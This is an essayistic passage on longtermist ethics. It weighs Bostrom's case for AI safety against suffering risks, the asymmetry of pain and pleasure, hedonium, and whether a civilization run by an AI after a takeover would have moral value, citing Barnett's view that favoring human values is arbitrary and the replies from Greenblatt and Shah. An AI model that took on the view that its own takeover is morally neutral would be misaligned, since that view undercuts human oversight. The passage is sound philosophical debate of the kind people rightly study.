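If the guess is roughly right, the case for AI safety may not depend on a vast future. At a 75 percent risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, a billion dollars saves 60 million people now alive in expectation, for about $17 each. At a 0.1 percent risk, it saves 80,000 for $12,500 each, about three times what it costs to save a life with bednets. At that lower risk, AI safety would do as much good per dollar as bednets only if a donor also counted about 17 billion future people, which is less than a five-hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's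 smallest estimate.

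## What if the future is bad, or belongs to machines?

Bostrom expects future lives to be worth living partly because a civilization able to settle space could probably make them so. But people do not always prevent suffering when they can. Rich countries could afford to treat farm animals well, yet they have mostly used new technology to keep more animals in worse conditions.

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a chance of about 70 percent that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. He leaves happiness out of this estimate, so he is not predicting that the future would be bad overall. Settlers might carry wild animals to other planets, and most wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. Scientists might simulate evolution in enough detail that the simulated animals felt pain. Owners of large computer systems might also find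 it useful to run trillions of programs that learn through something like pain.

Settlers could also reduce suffering, for example by rescuing animals on other planets. Tomasik doubts that this would make up for the suffering that settlement would add. Nobody has found any such animals, and life on a planet uses only a tiny share of its star's energy. A civilization that collected the remaining energy could run vastly more minds. By the same kind of multiplication Bostrom uses, even a low rate of suffering among those minds would add up to more than the planets ever held.

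The answer could change if somebody else would settle the same stars. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that settlers with human values would cause half as much suffering as aliens would, and that settlers from Earth have an even chance of holding human values. If they don't, they cause as much suffering as aliens. The expected suffering from Earth's settlement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 times what aliens would cause, so settlement from Earth reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75 percent. Tomasik finds that hard to believe. But if Hanson and colleagues are right about grabby civilizations, one of them would almost certainly take whatever we left empty, and on Tomasik's numbers even someone who cared only about suffering should want humans to settle space.

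### When the same numbers favor delay

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor use "suffering risks", or s-risks, to mean events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), they compare preventing extinction to buying tickets in a lottery over all possible futures. A few tickets win a utopia, many win a mixture of happiness and suffering, and some win horrors. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering.

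Suppose a share b of the settled population has lives as bad as everyone else's are good, and suffering counts w times as much as happiness. The future is worth having only if

(1 − b) − wb > 0, which gives w < (1 − b)/b.

If 1 percent of people are miserable, anyone who gives suffering less than 99 times the weight of happiness should still judge the future good. If 10 percent are miserable, the weight must be less than 9. Someone who weighs the two equally should object only if more than half are miserable. But at a weight of 200, counting a happy life as 1, a population with 1 percent in misery has an average value of 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 per person. Each second of delay would then be about as good as Bostrom thought it was bad.

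Someone who expects a settled future to be bad would agree with Bostrom that whether space is settled matters far more than when, but would want to prevent settlement. If that future would last a billion years, lowering the chance of settlement from 80 to 79 percent would prevent as much expected harm as delaying settlement by 12.5 million years.

Althaus and Gloor are less pessimistic. They expect more happiness than suffering in the future if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, but they think most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures. They object mainly to people who put the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one, which seems far too confident given how little anyone knows. Almost nobody would weigh suffering heavily enough to prefer extinction at that ratio, though many people might at ten to one.

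They don't recommend trying to stop settlement either. They want to rule out the worst outcomes, for example by studying how advanced AI could cause suffering and preventing those failures first. Tomasik proposes a bargain in which people worried about suffering let others spread into space in return for safeguards, such as limits on simulations and on exporting wildlife. He expects the technology's developers to hold most of the power anyway, so opposing them outright would probably fail and discredit concern about suffering. This approach seems right even for someone who accepts his 70 percent estimate, because most people want less suffering but hardly anyone wants an empty universe.

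### Would the settlers fight?

Torres attacked maxipok in 2018 with a different prediction. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, Torres argued that settling space would lead to what Hobbes called a war of all against all. Hobbes thought people without a common government would fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation. Torres expected settlers to evolve into different species, live too far apart to share a government, and build weapons too powerful and varied for deterrence to work. Torres therefore proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and concluded that for space settlement, "the longer the delay, the better".

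Although Danaher mistakenly describes Bostrom as urging haste, he has a good reply to Torres. He argues that isolation might make war less likely, because settlements that share no resources and rarely hear from one another have little to fight about. He adds that people who plan around remote worst cases may be the most inclined to strike first.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković disputes the physics of the galaxy-destroying weapons Torres had mentioned. He calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take more energy than converting 3,000 suns entirely into energy would release, and that the attack would last tens of millions of years. He also notes that a message takes minutes to reach Mars and years to reach a nearby star, delays that ancient empires could have managed. Torres's argument about distance applies mainly to settlements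 thousands of light years apart.

Smaller weapons could still kill everyone in a star system, so this does not rule out terrible wars. But total utilitarians choose by expected value, not by the worst case alone. To persuade them, Torres would need to show that the misery caused by the wars would probably outweigh the happiness in the rest of the settled future.

### Is pain cheaper than pleasure?

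One reason for pessimism is that the worst experiences seem stronger than the best. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that most of us would not accept a minute of torture in return for a minute of any joy, however great. If pain is naturally stronger than pleasure, a civilization could easily produce more suffering than happiness from the same resources.

Carl Shulman doubted that this would hold for designed minds. In a 2012 blog post, "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?", he compared hedonium with dolorium, its equivalent for pain. He saw no reason to expect a difference, so he assumed that a joule of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. Evolution made pain stronger in animals because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a moment but can rarely gain as many at once. An engineer designing a mind would not have to copy that imbalance.

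If Shulman is right, the balance depends on what people choose to build. Some people would like to make hedonium, and hardly anyone would want dolorium, though someone might make it to carry out a threat. If he is wrong, a little dolorium could cancel out much more hedonium. For example, if a unit of pain took only a tenth as much energy as a unit of pleasure, using just over 9 percent of a galaxy's energy for dolorium would cancel the pleasure from using the rest for hedonium.

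Knutsson (2017) replied that the question may have no meaning until someone defines a unit of pleasure. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride uses more energy. One proposed unit is the smallest difference a person can notice, but a machine might register millions of tiny differences without feeling anything we would call intense. Knutsson adds that dolorium might take fewer resources to build even if it used energy no more efficiently than hedonium. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions the symmetry more directly. If pleasure is mostly relief from wants and discomforts, the best possible state is perfect contentment, and no state is better than contentment by as much as agony is worse.

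I think symmetry is a reasonable first guess, but Knutsson's objection is hard to answer. It is also awkward for Bostrom, because a total utilitarian needs units of happiness and suffering to say that a settled galaxy is good at all.

### A galaxy for ourselves

Bostrom's 2003 argument requires only that the settlers of space live well and descend in some sense from intelligent life on Earth, and his larger estimate already consists of simulated people. If machines could be happier than we are on the same energy, a total utilitarian should be glad to see them take our place. The stars' energy would be wasted only if our successors' lives had no value.

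The extreme case is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The most efficient kind would probably have no memories, friendships or curiosity, because pleasure may not require them. Someone who values these things can accept Bostrom's argument and still think hedonium is a poor use of a galaxy. But a total utilitarian who cares only about pleasure should want to turn everything within reach, including us, into hedonium.

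In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that discovers that maximizing pleasure is morally right. He suggests a compromise in which the AI turns almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but leaves a preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. He says he would be inclined to prefer this, though it means not always doing what morality requires. Häggström discusses the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014).

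The preserve's one galaxy is only 0.000000005 percent of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, so to a total utilitarian, giving one up is about as bad as waiting four months. Promising people a preserve could easily be worth that loss if it makes them less likely to resist, and so makes a good future more likely. If the chance of a good future is 80 percent, the gain outweighs the loss as long as the promise raises that chance by more than one in 25 billion.

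But if the AI has already won and needs nobody's consent, Häggström points out that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant. The choice might be between 10²⁴ thriving beings and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He thinks that choosing the smaller number would be worse, by the utilitarian's standard, than every other immoral act in history. He compares calling the loss a small fraction to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are unharmed. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

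A smaller preserve has the same problem. By Bostrom's figures, keeping just the solar system for ourselves would prevent about 10²⁵ lives a century. A total utilitarian can accept this loss for the sake of cooperation, or because pleasure may not be all that matters, but can't insist on the preserve without one of those reasons.

### Would unaligned AI waste the stars?

Many people who want to slow AI down assume that an AI with the wrong goals, such as one that turns everything into paperclips, would create nothing of value. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether this was right in his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" He distinguished an AI whose own experiences matter from an AI that wants things we would be glad to see happen. He thought the second mattered far more for the long run, because what an AI wants determines what it does with the stars.

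Christiano argued that it was worth studying which AIs would make good successors, in case aligning AI with human values proved too difficult. In an example he called implausible, people simulate evolution until it produces a civilization, check that its members are kind, and then give them control of the real world. They would not share our exact values, but we might still be glad that they existed. He did not think just any AI would do. He wrote that people who feel we should welcome our AI descendants are comparing them to children, but that it would be just as accurate to imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe to maximize something like profit.

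Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is much more optimistic. He argues that Bostrom's case for safety doesn't carry over from asteroids to AI, because an asteroid could leave the universe empty while an AI that replaced us would probably build a civilization of its own. He gives three main reasons to think that this civilization might be about as valuable as ours:

- **It may well be conscious.** Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved more than once, sophisticated AIs may have it too. An AI could enjoy making paperclips, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch.
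- **Its values may not be very strange.** Developers train AI largely on human writing, so it will probably pick up many human ideas about what is good.
- **Humans set a low bar.** Few people are total utilitarians. Most would rather protect a wilderness than fill it with computers running happy minds, and Barnett expects them to spend most of their wealth on themselves.

Matthew Barnett concludes that aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that, from an impartial point of view, favoring human values over AI values is "largely arbitrary and baseless".

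The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Greenblatt expects nearly all the value in the future to come from people who try to create it. Suppose a galaxy used for this purpose is worth 1,000 times as much as one whose inhabitants are happy only as a side effect of other goals. If humans devote 10 percent of their galaxies to creating value and AIs devote 0.1 percent, the human future is worth about 50 times as much, even if the AIs are fully conscious. Greenblatt thinks that if 10 percent of people wanted to create value, they might even get most of the computing power, because the others would compete for things like land on Earth and sell their share of distant stars cheaply.

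Shah's reply was statistical. If there were a million possible sets of values and humans held a thousand of them, including utilitarianism, a future guided by human values would give utilitarianism a weight of one in 1,000. An AI with values drawn at random would give it an expected weight of one in a million. Because we already know that some humans are utilitarians, utilitarians can expect a worse result from a random draw than from human values.

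Barnett answered that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, and that future generations of humans will also have different values from ours. He thought creating happy experiences is a simple enough goal that many kinds of mind might adopt it. He also argued that value need not come from altruism, since an AI that gave itself intense pleasure for selfish reasons would add just as much to total happiness.

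Barnett is right that we shouldn't assume an AI's future would be worthless. But Greenblatt and Shah have the better argument, which is that we should expect more value from a human future. An AI can learn everything humans have written about happiness without wanting it, and training might give it goals unrelated to its own experiences. Its future could also be worse than nothing. Tomasik notes that even a paperclip maximizer would want scientists, robots and experiments, and might not care about any suffering this involved.

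### What is left of safety before speed?

Let u be the value of a future run by unaligned AI, as a share of the value of one guided by humans, and suppose that the only alternative to a human future is an AI takeover. If the chance of takeover is 20 percent and a precaution lowers it to 19, Bostrom's exchange rate becomes

d = 0.01(1 − u)T / (0.81 + 0.19u).

The results for a future of a billion years are as follows.

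| Value of the AI's future (u) | Delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as ours is good) | 32 million years |
| 0 (worthless) | 12.3 million years |
| 0.5 | 5.5 million years |
| 0.9 | 1 million years |
| 0.999 | 10,000 years |
| 1 (as good as ours) | none |

If u is 1, as Barnett finds plausible, an AI takeover is not an existential catastrophe for a total utilitarian, and preventing it does not justify even a day's delay. If u is above 1, preventing it does harm. But if the human future is even slightly better in expectation, preventing a takeover justifies years of delay. Barnett's argument therefore works against Bostrom's exchange rate only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value or the AI's is better.

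The value of a civilization run by AI matters more once other dangers are included. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent risk of failure, which falls by 10 percent a year, and the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year. The best waiting time for a total utilitarian drops from about 30 years to about seven if failure leaves an AI civilization 90 percent as good as ours. If that civilization would be more than roughly 95 percent as good, a total utilitarian does best to launch at once, because a nuclear war or plague that left no successors would be a much greater loss than a takeover.

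If Barnett's assumptions are right, people who want to delay AI need some other reason. One is that a takeover might kill everyone now alive. Barnett thinks this risk makes alignment research clearly worthwhile, but he opposes long delays because people would die while waiting for better medicine. He cites the economist Chad Jones, who found that people might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for the wealth that AI could bring. Jones's result depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If it loses value a little faster than he assumed, people should be far more cautious, unless AI also lengthens their lives. Even if AI does lengthen lives, waiting for months or years is often best in Bostrom's 2026 models.

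Another reason is that the survival of humanity may matter in itself. Barnett rejects this view as favoritism towards our own species, and objects that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by a century to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Many people would still find the view appealing, perhaps because they value humanity as Frick does, the way we value an endangered language. But one planet inhabited by humans would be enough for them, so they would have no reason to mind if machines took everything else.
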